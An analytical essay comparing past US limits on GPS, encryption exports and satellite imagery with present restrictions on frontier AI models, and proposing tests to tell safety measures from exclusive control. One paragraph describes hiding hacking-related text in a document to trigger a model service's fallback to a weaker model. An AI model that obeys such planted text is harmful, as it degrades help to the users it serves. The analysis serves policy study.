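The restrictions on AI models are too recent for anyone to know how they will end. In the 1990s the United States restricted access to satellite navigation, encryption and commercial satellite images, three other technologies in which it led the world. It dropped the main limits on navigation and encryption in 2000 and loosened the best-known limit on images in 2020.

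### GPS and Selective Availability

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of American military satellites that broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver calculates its position from how long the signals take to arrive. One signal is open to everyone, and another is encrypted for the US military and users it authorises.

The designers of GPS expected the open signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the encrypted one to about 10. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller difference, because the open signal was more accurate than expected. A Joint Chiefs of Staff report in the late 1970s therefore recommended limiting civilians to an accuracy of 300 to 500 metres to protect national security. The Pentagon settled on 500 metres, then announced a change to 100 metres in 1983.

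In March 1990 the Pentagon began degrading the open GPS signal with a technique called Selective Availability. It made the satellites' clocks wrong by a small, varying amount, and the satellites could also broadcast false details of their orbits. Radio signals travel 100 metres in a third of a millionth of a second, so even a tiny clock error distorted the measured distance. The errors followed a code, so military receivers with the right keys could remove them. Civilians could not quickly average the errors out because of the way they varied, according to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*.

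Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, describes the original purpose of restricting GPS as ensuring that the US military got more out of it than anyone else. That makes the safety and control explanations hard to separate. The Pentagon wanted to keep enemies from aiming missiles accurately, which is a safety reason, but it also wanted an advantage for its own side, and in a war these aims are nearly the same.

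The military's exemption failed almost at once. American forces did not have enough military receivers for the Gulf War, so many depended on the civilian signal. The government set the error to zero in September 1990, less than six months after introducing it, and did not restore it until July 1991. It later set the error to zero again for the first operations in Haiti.

Civilians meanwhile had a cheap way around the restriction, called differential GPS:

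1. Someone places a receiver at a spot whose exact position they already know.
2. The receiver compares the GPS signals with what they should be at that spot, which reveals the error in each one.
3. A transmitter broadcasts the corrections.
4. Other receivers in the area apply them to their own readings.

The method works because receivers near one another have nearly the same errors, whether these come from the atmosphere or from the Pentagon's deliberate degradation of the signal. The table compares horizontal accuracy with and without Selective Availability. The measured figures come from *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, and the general figure for the signal after Selective Availability ended comes from the *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001).

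| Type of GPS | With Selective Availability | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian signal, official figure | 100 metres | 10 to 20 metres or better |
| Civilian signal, measured at a station in Kentucky in May 2000 | 45.0 metres | 6.3 metres |
| Differential GPS | 1 to 7 metres | About the same |

In 1995, the official accuracy of GPS was 21 metres for the military signal and 100 metres for the civilian signal, by the same measure. A surveyor using differential GPS could get a more accurate position than the military signal was specified to provide.

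The Pentagon knew about differential GPS but thought enemies would usually use the uncorrected signal because it was easier. It also argued that its forces could jam or destroy any correction stations that mattered. The National Research Council disagreed, because a station could be running in less than an hour and could transmit at low power or in short bursts that were hard to detect. An enemy sophisticated enough to build GPS-guided weapons could presumably set up such a station. An enemy who wanted only to terrorise a city would not need one, since an error of 100 metres would not prevent that.

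The council's argument is stronger, because the Pentagon's point holds only for enemies with little technical skill. The American government was also paying to remove the error it was adding to the signal. The Coast Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army Corps of Engineers planned correction systems that would together cover the whole United States. Russia's satellite system, GLONASS, did not degrade its signal at all.

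The council, which belongs to the National Academies, recommended setting the error to zero immediately and deactivating the feature after three years. In a war, American forces could jam the open signal around the battlefield and rely on the encrypted one. Jamming would also deny an enemy differential GPS, without affecting users elsewhere.

The government took five years to follow this advice. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), President Clinton ended Selective Availability from midnight on 1 May, six years before the deadline he had set in 1996. He promised civilians up to ten times the accuracy. He argued that transport, science and commerce would benefit, that threat assessments predicted minimal harm to national security, and that the military had shown it could deny GPS to a particular region. In 2007 the government decided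 to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to its page on *Selective Availability*, so a later president could not simply switch it back on.

### The rivals to GPS

Lewis adds a reason that Clinton did not mention. The White House feared that Selective Availability was encouraging other countries to build their own systems, especially Europe's planned Galileo. Lopez reported that a 1995 study for Congress had similarly found that the degraded signal sustained foreign doubts about relying on GPS.

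By 2000 it was too late to dissuade Europe from building its own system. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) had already proposed one at an estimated cost of €2.2 to €2.9 billion. The Commission objected mainly to dependence on GPS and said much less about accuracy. It warned that ships and aircraft would rely for their safety on satellites Europe did not control, that the owner could start charging once everyone depended on them, and that European companies would be at a disadvantage in a market that might be worth €40 billion by 2005. The Commission had asked about sharing control of GPS, but the United States had refused, primarily for military reasons.

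Ending Selective Availability improved the signal but left the United States in control of GPS. Lewis thinks there was no chance that Washington would have switched GPS off for Europe, and for that reason many Americans suspected the Europeans of other motives. But President Jacques Chirac warned that without Galileo Europe would become an American "vassal", and a promise to keep GPS on does not answer that objection. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, warned his European counterparts in a letter that Galileo's signals could overlap with the new American military signal. By 2003 the United States had accepted that it could not stop the project, and in 2004 it settled for making the two systems compatible. Galileo began its first services in 2016, so Europe remained dependent on GPS for 17 years after the Commission's proposal.

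China links its own system, BeiDou, to an incident in 1996. Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, quotes a retired senior officer on the missiles that China fired into the sea near Taiwan that year. The first hit its target, but the army lost track of the next two, and the officer blamed the United States for denying it GPS. China had started work on BeiDou in 1994, so the incident could have prompted only the later, larger version. Selective Availability is unlikely to have caused the loss, because the US government could apply it only to the whole world at once. Jamming or a fault in the missiles might explain it. The officer's account is better evidence of why China's army wanted its own satellites than of what the Americans did.

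India's version concerns the Kargil War, which India and Pakistan fought over mountain posts in Kashmir in the summer of 1999. ThePrint states as fact that the United States denied India GPS access that would have revealed Pakistani troop positions, and that India built its own system, NavIC, as a result. GPS could not have revealed those positions, because a receiver finds only its own location. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites a 2014 newspaper article for the vaguer claim that the United States had reportedly denied India "vital satellite information".

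In *Is it true that the United States had denied GPS to India*, the Indian defence analyst Ajey Lele (2016) looked for official evidence of a denial and found none in public sources, only a few references in the media. Lele also dates the development of NavIC to around 2010, more than a decade after the war.

There is good evidence that India could use the civilian signal. Canary Trap quotes a passage from Lambeth (2012), *Airpower at 18,000’*, a history of the air campaign, about MiG-21 pilots who made night bombing raids with stopwatches and GPS receivers in their cockpits. Few Indian aircraft had GPS fitted when the fighting began because of a shortage of equipment. The history attributes the air force's poor early results to small, hidden targets, simple bombsights and thin air that made bombs overshoot. India improved its accuracy with laser-guided bombs.

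India may have asked for something else, such as the encrypted military signal or satellite photographs, and the United States may have refused. No public document shows whether this happened. The Kargil story should not count as a case of a country losing access to GPS, though Indian leaders have found it persuasive. When India completed its satellite constellation in 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told scientists that the country had depended on others' systems and was now self-reliant.

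### The limits on exporting encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. An attacker who cannot find a flaw in the method can still try every possible key, and each additional bit in the key doubles the number to try. American intelligence agencies did not want strong encryption to spread abroad because they could no longer read what they intercepted. But companies needed it to protect online payments.

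Until 1996, the U.S. government controlled exports of most encryption as munitions, and then moved them to the Commerce Department's rules. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export ordinary encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The limit was 512 bits for RSA, a different kind of encryption that browsers used to exchange keys. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, and banks could get permission to use stronger products abroad. Netscape therefore offered Americans a version of its web browser with strong encryption and gave everyone else a version with weaker encryption.

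In 1995 members of the "cypherpunks" mailing list organised a public attack on a 40-bit key. Peter Trei, who took part, recalled in *On 40-bit encryption* (2014) that the search took about 300 personal computers three weeks. The table shows how long the same computers would have needed to search for longer keys at the same speed.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time at the 1995 group's speed |
|---|---|---|
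| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 3 weeks |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | About 3,800 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 2 × 10²⁵ years |

More and faster computers soon made 56-bit keys breakable too. Volunteers first broke one in 1997, after several months, and by 2000 it took less than a day. No realistic amount of hardware could have broken a 128-bit key, so a limit on key length could be very effective against users who obeyed it.

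Trei argues that foreign customers no longer wanted American security products after the 1995 demonstration discredited official assurances that 40 bits was good enough. By his account, the government responded within months by raising the limit to 56 bits. Bao (2014), replying in the same discussion, points out that companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to add "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The export version of IBM's Lotus Notes was already a related compromise. It used 64-bit keys but gave the National Security Agency 24 of the bits, so the agency had only 40 to guess. Few customers wanted products like these, and the government later dropped the condition.

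People abroad could get strong encryption without waiting for permission, because the mathematics was in textbooks and journals and foreign companies could write their own software. Supporters of PGP, an American program for encrypting email, printed its source code as a book, which the export rules allowed. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court, arguing that source code is speech. He won in the trial court and on appeal. But the appeals court had agreed to rehear the case when the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became settled precedent. One contributor whom Reinhold (2014) quotes considers the lawsuit the main reason for the change.

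On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any strength. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the change as the outcome of a long struggle between the computer industry and the government. That account seems more accurate than one that credits a single cause. The demonstrations, foreign competition and lawsuits all made the limit harder to defend, and companies with a lot of money at stake kept opposing it.

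### What the weak ciphers did in 2015

Software developers had built the export-grade ciphers into the programs that secure websites, and many left them there after 2000 so that old browsers would still work. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), experts thought this was harmless because they believed that a modern browser and website would choose strong encryption, that hardly any websites offered the weak kind, and that breaking a 512-bit key for every connection would be too much trouble.

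In March 2015, researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and IMDEA revealed an attack that became known as FREAK:

1. The attacker gets between a browser and a website, for instance on a café's wireless network.
2. The attacker changes the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
3. A website that still supports this sends a 512-bit key, and a bug makes the browser accept it.
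4. The attacker breaks the key and can read or change whatever passes between them.

Some websites used the same weak key for a long time, so an attacker could break it once and use the result repeatedly. The CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) confirmed that affected programs accepted such keys even without requesting them. The NSA's own public website was also at risk.

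Censys' *The FREAK Attack* found that on 3 March 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to the attack. That figure soon fell to 6.5% as administrators disabled the old ciphers. Logjam, a similar attack on another method of exchanging keys, followed in May. *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, slides by the cryptographer Nadia Heninger, reports that it exposed 8% of popular sites. A third attack, DROWN, exposed 25% of them in March 2016. These percentages count sites that an attacker could have exploited, and the number of people harmed may have been small.

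The limit on exporting strong encryption also ended up harming Americans, who had always been allowed to use it. In 2015, an attacker could still force an American's browser to use a weak cipher meant for foreigners. The government had lifted the limit 15 years earlier, but it had no way to remove the weak ciphers from everyone's software.

### Four ways to restrict satellite images

Since the 1990s American companies have needed a government licence to take and sell detailed satellite images. The government has restricted access in several ways:

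| Restriction | How it works | Who goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Shutter control | Officials order licensed companies to stop taking or selling images of an area | Everyone except the government |
| Limit on images of Israel | Licences cap the level of detail | All customers of American companies |
| Afghan purchase of 2001 | The government buys exclusive rights | Everyone except the government |
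| Suspension of Ukraine in 2025 | The government closes accounts on a portal it pays for | One country's users |

Shutter control goes back to a 1994 policy on commercial satellites. The policy let companies sell sharper images, but the government kept the right to interrupt sales when national security or foreign policy required it. According to Lewis, the policy's supporters in government believed that tight controls would only drive other countries to build their own satellites.

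When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to images of the country from Ikonos, a satellite run by the company Space Imaging. It paid about $1.9 million a month for about two months. Officials said the images were useful to the military, which was probably true, but the United States already had much sharper spy satellites. The contract also kept the images from journalists and aid groups without an official ban that a news organisation could have challenged in court. One contract was enough because Ikonos had almost no commercial competition at its resolution of about one metre.

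The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, limits how detailed commercial satellite images of Israel can be. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told NPR that there is no such limit for the United States itself (Michigan Public, 2023).

From 1998 the limit was 2 metres, so each dot in an image covered a square 2 metres across. Brothers (2020), in a briefing for the Commerce Department's advisers, notes that it applied to every type of instrument. In July 2020 the department changed the limit to 0.4 metres, which allowed 25 times as many dots, so a car that had covered about two dots now covered about fifty. The change helped archaeologists as well as journalists and human-rights groups. Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, describes the campaign that he and a late colleague, Andrea Zerbini, led because the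 limit interfered with their work on endangered sites.

The suspension of Ukraine's access was much more selective. On 6 March 2025, after the United States paused intelligence sharing, Ukrainians lost access to an American government portal that supplies commercial satellite images, including Maxar's. The agency that runs the portal told Seyler (2025) that it was following the administration's directive on support to Ukraine. Maxar confirmed that the government had suspended the Ukrainian accounts and said its other customer programmes had not changed, according to Arab News. Access began to return on 12 March, a day after talks between the two countries led the United States to lift its restrictions on military aid (Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025)).

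The agency did not suggest that Ukraine had misused the images. The timing suggests bargaining, which makes this the clearest example among these cases of a government using access to pressure a user it had previously trusted. Ukraine could still look for images elsewhere, but any delay would make them less useful to an army that needs same-day images.

### The foreign-availability test

Under the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, a company may get a licence for satellite images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than those already available from commercial sources, so the limit is meant to change as commercial images improve. In practice, the Commerce Department looks at what foreign companies sell. It raised the permitted detail in 2020 after finding that images at 0.4 metres were "readily and consistently available" from them, according to its *Notice of Findings Regarding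 Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery With Respect to Israel* (2020).

American export law has a more general version of this foreign-availability test. Officials ask whether buyers can get a comparable product from a foreign source in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. If they can, American companies lose sales and the control protects nobody. The test is similar to the idea of marginal risk, but it measures only whether a restriction still works, not how dangerous the product is.

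The history of the Israel limit shows how slowly such a test can operate. French satellite images at a resolution of around half a metre had been available since about 2012, but the 2-metre limit stayed in place for roughly eight more years. The law set no timetable, and whether images are "readily and consistently available" is a matter of judgement. The test also allowed American companies to sell only images as sharp as those foreign sellers offered. When war broke out in October 2023, American companies still could not release their sharpest images of Israel, according to Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*.

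Another weakness of the test is that the least careful supplier sets the standard. If one foreign company starts selling something dangerous, then under the test the government should let American companies sell it too. This makes sense when the foreign company can supply everyone who wants the product, but less sense when its version is expensive, hard to use or limited to a few customers, because the American restriction may then still stop many people from getting it.

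The test would end restrictions on AI much sooner, provided that officials applied it promptly. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only six to seven months behind in hacking ability, so a restriction on that ability would lose its justification after around half a year, whereas the 2-metre limit lasted 22 years. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it reported that a Chinese model could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. But officials would have to test the whole ability they were worried about, because a foreign model that matches Fable 5 on a few flaws may still be far behind Mythos at writing exploits.

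### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

The supplier of a hosted model such as Claude or GPT can block one person, one subject or one country, and can restore access just as quickly. The satellite image portal that Ukraine lost access to worked the same way. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and could not identify individual civilian receivers, so GPS did not allow this kind of selective control. Encryption was even harder to control, because nobody can take back a mathematical method from people who have already read about it.

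An open-weight model is more like encryption. Once a developer has published the weights, people can copy them as they copied PGP, and a later export rule can restrict only future models. Encryption was easier to reproduce and run, however, because a capable programmer could write a strong encryption program from a textbook and use it on a home computer. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power even for someone who knows the method, and large models are expensive to run.

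A frontier model resembles a satellite system in that only a few countries and companies can afford to build one. But rivals to GPS took decades to build, whereas developers have been matching one another's models within months. If that continues, exclusive access to an AI model will be much briefer than America's lead in navigation was. If one developer pulls far ahead, GPS becomes the better comparison, and Europe's experience with it suggests that dependence could last long after everyone has recognised the problem.

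Being able to cut off a single user also changes who has a reason to oppose a restriction. Selective Availability gave American hikers, truckers and pilots the same degraded signal as foreign armies, so many people had a reason to want it gone. The export order of June 2026 also ended up shutting out everyone, and lasted 18 days. Ukraine's suspension was even shorter, so broad restrictions do not always end sooner, but Ukraine had a government to negotiate for it. A small company that alone loses access to a model has no government negotiating for it and no large group of other users affected by the same restriction.

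Precise restrictions also have advantages, because a supplier that can restrict only everyone or no one may keep a useful technology from millions of people to stop a few. The Pentagon could stop degrading GPS worldwide partly because it had learned to deny the signal in one region. Likewise, classifiers allowed Anthropic to release Fable 5 to the public.

Differential GPS has only a partial equivalent in AI. It worked because the owner of a reference station knew the station's exact position and could measure the error in the GPS reading. Users of a weakened model can do something similar only when they can check its results. Someone who wants a working exploit can run an older model many times and keep whatever succeeds, so restricting access may make such tasks more expensive without preventing them. Long-range strategic advice is harder to check, so a gap between the public model and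 a restricted one would be harder to close there.

Services that switch between a strong model and a weaker one may face a danger similar to that of the weak export ciphers. Fable 5 passed certain requests to an older model, so an attacker might hide text about hacking in a document to trigger the switch and give the reader worse help. This would be a modest nuisance compared with FREAK, especially since Fable notifies the user of the change. A hidden reduction in quality, such as Anthropic first applied to work on frontier models, would be riskier because the victim would have no warning. An AI developer could remove the weaker mode from its own servers in a day, whereas nobody could remove the export ciphers that quickly.

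Hosted models also give the supplier information that GPS never did. A GPS receiver does not transmit, so the Pentagon did not learn who was using the civilian signal or where they were going. An AI developer can see what its customers ask, even when they are competitors or foreign governments, unless it has arranged not to. This helps the developer catch criminals, but it also makes depending on a foreign model more uncomfortable than depending on GPS was.

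The public also knew how much accuracy the civilian GPS signal lacked, because the Pentagon published figures for both the civilian and military signals. The National Research Council could use those figures to argue that the restriction was no longer justified. No comparable figures exist for the gap between the models AI developers use internally and the ones they sell, so an outside committee could not make the same assessment today.

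## Telling safety measures from exclusive control: the cases compared

Outsiders cannot yet measure how far a developer's private models are ahead of the ones it sells. They can often see how a restriction works, though, and how the people behind it treat competitors, critics and themselves. Eight questions help to tell the safety explanation from the control explanation:

1. Does the limit cover only the dangerous capability?
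2. Does the model add much danger, given what people can already do with other tools?
3. Has the restricting party published its criteria?
4. Who decides, and can anyone challenge the decision?
5. Does the limit treat rivals and allies alike?
6. Does the restricting party limit itself?
7. Can outsiders test the model?
8. Has the limit loosened as safeguards improved?

A sincere safety measure can do badly on several of these, especially in its first weeks, when nobody has had time to write rules.

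### Limits broader than the danger

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* starts from the principle that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. This rules out both opening every new capability to everyone and using fears about frontier systems to lock down systems that pose little risk. Someone seeking control has a reason to lock down low-risk systems, but someone who cares only about safety does not.

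A limit can be too broad for innocent reasons. In April, Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview because it lacked safeguards good enough to block only the model's hacking abilities. Breadth is a better sign of control once a narrower method exists. One existed by late June, when OpenAI's limited preview covered the cheaper model Terra as well as Sol. A LessWrong post, *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access*, suggests that OpenAI may have given the models separate names partly so that officials would restrict only the strongest, though access to both was limited at launch.

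### Marginal risk

The question about other tools comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who wanted to know how much danger open-weight models add to what already exists. They set out six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this misuse would happen without the model.
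3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they checked seven earlier studies against these steps, they found six incomplete. They provisionally judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers and defenders had used automated tools for this for years. They judged it much higher for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let people with no skill produce these images and nobody can withdraw the models once they are released.

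The 2024 result for software flaws depended on an assumption, listed under the framework's sixth step, that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Mythos Preview's sudden improvement at writing exploits called that assumption into question. Citing the result in April 2026 as a reason to release the model would have misused the framework, which requires a fresh analysis when the facts change.

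The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own. If companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly because it thinks the others will. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk climbs unnoticed because the baseline keeps moving. In an invented example, ten successive releases that each increase the existing risk by 5% increase it by 63% in total, although no single increase looks important.

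Some companies compare the added risk of releasing a model with that of competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind a lower score because its framework allows the company to justify a release this way.

People who want to restrict a model can also choose a baseline that helps their case. Officials can compare the model with a world without AI, which makes nearly any frontier model look dangerous. A party that changes its baseline to suit itself gives some evidence about its motives. Anthropic argued against the export-control order by showing that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. It appears to have published no similar comparison for its own limit on AI development, although competitors' models could presumably help with much of the same work.

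Open-weight models justify more caution than hosted ones because a developer cannot take back weights once they are released. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend lower test thresholds for triggering extra precautions with open-weight models. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models, so this advice is inconvenient for their employer. Safety can therefore easily explain why a developer would sell access to a model but keep its weights private.

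Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or account for unforeseen dangers. A restriction can look justified on marginal risk and still be a mistake if releasing the model would have done more good than harm.

### Published criteria and appeals

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, is mainly concerned with whether anyone is accountable for access tiers. It asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what people excluded from a tier can do about it. It contrasts the US government's early access to models, which depends on a classified threshold, with the EU AI Office's powers to demand information and evaluate models, which are set out in a public law.

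De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She distinguishes between a governance process, which has published thresholds and deadlines, and discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. She proposes a time limit for each review, and the developer could release the model if time ran out. Officials would have to choose one of five outcomes, from full release to a restriction under a named law, and give written reasons. The developer could appeal to another authority.

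De Mooy calls these the minimum rights that companies have in every other regulated field, including export controls. That seems optimistic given the June export order, since Anthropic says the letter it received contained no specific details.

She also argues that rules can be clear even when the methods behind them are secret. For decades the government published the key lengths at which encryption software needed an export licence, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Published criteria do help accountability, because they make favouritism easier to notice, but they do not make a restriction worthwhile. The published 40-bit limit was a bad rule, because foreigners could get stronger encryption elsewhere.

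### Rivals, outside testers and self-restraint

The remaining tests draw mostly on the recommendations in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson and colleagues advise developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole use of them, and to disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power. They also want security strong enough to prevent a company's senior executives from making unauthorised use of a model that has no safeguards.

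These recommendations show why self-restraint is a useful sign. A developer worried that a capability is dangerous in anyone's hands should want rules for its own staff too. If it restricts only outsiders, it might sincerely believe that it is the safest user, but its policy would look the same as a bid for sole use.

Treating rivals and allies alike matters because those who restrict access can use access to reward or punish. The Stimson Center argues that officials can use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies that disagree with them, so the public should examine the political effects of such measures as well as their technical merits. But equal treatment is a limited test, because a government with good evidence that a company works for a hostile intelligence service ought to treat that company differently.

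Outside testing lets others check whether the danger is real. RUSI distinguishes testers from the other groups that want access, governments and the defenders who repair software, and notes that nobody has agreed how much access testers need. The EU's code of practice calls only for "appropriate access". Publishing the results matters too. De Mooy writes that, days after the June executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

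A limit on access that loosens as safeguards improve, as Anthropic's did when it released Fable 5, fits the safety explanation well. Why a limit loosens matters as much as how quickly it does. If it ends because the restricted party has made concessions, it may have been a bargaining tool.

### How the cases compare

The table applies the tests to six restrictions. It leaves out prices and ordinary account bans, which seldom concern a particular dangerous capability. It also leaves out the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government was punishing a supplier for limiting the government's own use of its models.

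| Test | Mythos Preview, April to June | Fable 5's limit on AI development | Export order of June | Preview of GPT-5.6 | Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies | Verified access for security work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers only the dangerous capability | No | Mostly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Marginal risk | High for exploits | Not shown | Little for Fable 5, more for Mythos 5 | Some for Sol, little for Terra | Not shown | High for the strongest models |
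| Published criteria | Only in general terms | Only in general terms | No | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Commerce Department | Officials and OpenAI | Anthropic | The developer, sometimes with US officials |
| Way to challenge it | None published | Complaint to Anthropic | Courts, but none ruled | None known | None known | Weak |
| Rivals and allies treated alike | Partly | No | No | Unknown | No | Mostly |
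| Restricting party limits itself | Slightly | No | No | Unknown | No | No sign of it |
| Outsiders can test the model | Yes | Not reliably at first | Very few | Government testers | Yes | Some |
| Loosened as safeguards improved | Yes, after 63 days | No | Yes, after 18 days, with promises | Yes, after 13 days | No | Anthropic's did, OpenAI's partly tightened |

Verified access looks most like a safety measure, although rejected applicants have little recourse. The limits on Mythos Preview also meet the most important criteria, because the danger was real, British government testers confirmed much of it, and Anthropic released a public version once it had safeguards. Their weakness was that Anthropic published no way to apply for access or appeal a refusal.

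Of these cases, Fable 5's limit on AI development looks most like an attempt to keep an advantage. The limit is narrow, but it applies to competitors, exempts Anthropic and has not been loosened. The ban on Chinese-owned companies has the clearest rule in the table, a 50% ownership threshold, but it also protects a lead, partly a national one. The evidence on the export order and the GPT-5.6 preview is mixed. Both ended quickly, which suggests a safety measure, but both gave officials influence under unpublished criteria, which points to exclusive control.

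Nearly every case does badly on appeals and self-restraint. These failings are serious, but they are too common to help much in identifying suspicious restrictions.

### How much a sign should change the probability

Some signs are much more informative than others, so adding up the good and bad results would be a mistake. The likelihood ratio measures how informative a sign is by comparing how probable it is under each explanation.

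The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an observer looks at 1,000 decisions about powerful models and thinks that 100 are meant to gain control and 900 to protect safety. Developers or governments restrict access in 90% of the control cases and 70% of the safety cases, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3. Secret criteria occur in 60% of all control cases and 20% of all safety cases, a ratio of 3. The last row of the table assumes that the two signs are independent within each group, meaning that secrecy is equally common in restricted and unrestricted cases.

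| What the observer has seen | Control cases | Safety cases | Probability of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A restriction | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| A restriction with secret criteria | 54 | 126 | 30% |

The restriction alone hardly changes the observer's mind, because the observer would expect it whether the motive was safety or exclusive control. Secret criteria are much stronger evidence of exclusive control, but safety is still the more likely explanation.

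The 30% depends on that assumption of independence, which is unlikely to hold because a developer that opens a model to everyone doesn't need criteria for choosing customers. If secret criteria occur only where access is restricted, then all 60 control cases and all 180 safety cases with secret criteria are also restricted, and the probability of control is 25%. The restriction then adds no evidence beyond the secret criteria, because they already imply it.

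The error grows as an observer adds more signs. Suppose the restriction with secret criteria also allows no appeal, and that the lack of an appeal, taken alone, is again found in 60% of control cases and 20% of safety cases. Treating it as independent of the secrecy raises the probability of control from 30% to 56%. But people can hardly appeal against criteria they cannot see, so the observer has mostly counted the same secrecy twice. If appeals are missing from 95% of the control cases with secret criteria and from 90% of the safety cases with them, the probability rises only to 31%.

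This is a real danger with the cases above. Sol's customer list is secret, which explains its poor results on criteria, appeals and the treatment of rivals. Together, those three results deserve little more weight than the secrecy alone.

The ratio also depends on who is being secretive. If an intelligence agency helps to run a scheme, secret criteria might occur in 90% of restricted control cases and 80% of restricted safety cases, because such agencies keep most things secret. Learning of the secrecy would then raise the probability of control from 12.5% to only about 14%. The same secrecy from a company that normally publishes its rules would be much stronger evidence of control.

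### When both motives are present

Both safety and control often motivate real decisions, but the calculation treats them as alternatives. The NSA, for example, could use early access to a new model to repair American systems. It also uses secret software flaws for spying, and Leicht points out that it could learn which of these flaws the model is likely to reveal and exploit them while they still work.

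It helps to ask which parts of a restriction a person concerned only with safety would want. That person would clearly want early testing by the NSA, but would not want the model used to attack other countries during the test period. A published rule against those attacks would hardly interfere with the safety purpose. If officials refused such a rule, their refusal would be stronger evidence about their motives than the testing is.

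Another possibility is that nobody had a consistent aim. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile. Repeated reversals don't fit well with a settled plan for control, but they still leave every developer dependent on what officials want at the time.

### Whether effect matters more than motive

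That dependence is a reason to think that motives are the wrong thing to examine. A restriction sincerely meant for safety can put a capability in as few hands as one adopted for selfish reasons. The people who made the decision may leave, and their successors will inherit the lists, the classifiers and the habit of obedience. Anthropic's promises about future models, for example, will outlast the export order that prompted them.

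This objection is largely right for someone designing a law, because a law should restrain whoever has the power, whether or not they currently mean well. Most of the eight tests still apply when the question changes, because published criteria, appeals, equal treatment, self-restraint and outside testing all limit what a restricting party can do with its power. A restriction that did well on all of them would be fairly safe even if the party imposing it had bad intentions.

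Motive still helps predict what will happen next. A company that restricts a model out of fear of attackers should relax the limit when it has better safeguards, and should welcome an outside body that takes over the awkward decisions. A company that wants the advantage that restriction brings will find new reasons to keep the limit. RUSI adds that a developer negotiating alone has little power to resist a government, but a shared standard for access would give companies grounds to refuse. A company that is sincere about safety has good reason to support such a standard.

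Comparable open-weight models also weaken any restriction, whatever its motive. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026) notes that DeepSeek published V4-Pro, a powerful open-weight model, six days before news broke that the White House opposed expanding Glasswing. No official could withdraw the model once it was published. But V4-Pro was probably well behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run. These models therefore weaken a restriction most for governments and large companies.

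### Imitating the safe pattern

A company that wants sole use of a capability and knows these tests could try to pass them by publishing impressive criteria, inviting friendly testers and announcing that the restriction is temporary. It could also use a government review as a credential. De Mooy notes that officials can encourage companies to take part in reviews by letting them say that their models completed one.

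Published criteria stop being evidence against control if those seeking control publish them as often as those restricting access for safety. In the invented figures, criteria are secret in 60% of restricted control cases and 20% of restricted safety cases, so they are published in 40% and 80%. Seeing published criteria would then lower the probability of control from 12.5% to about 7%. If those seeking control learn to publish criteria 80% of the time too, the probability stays at 12.5%.

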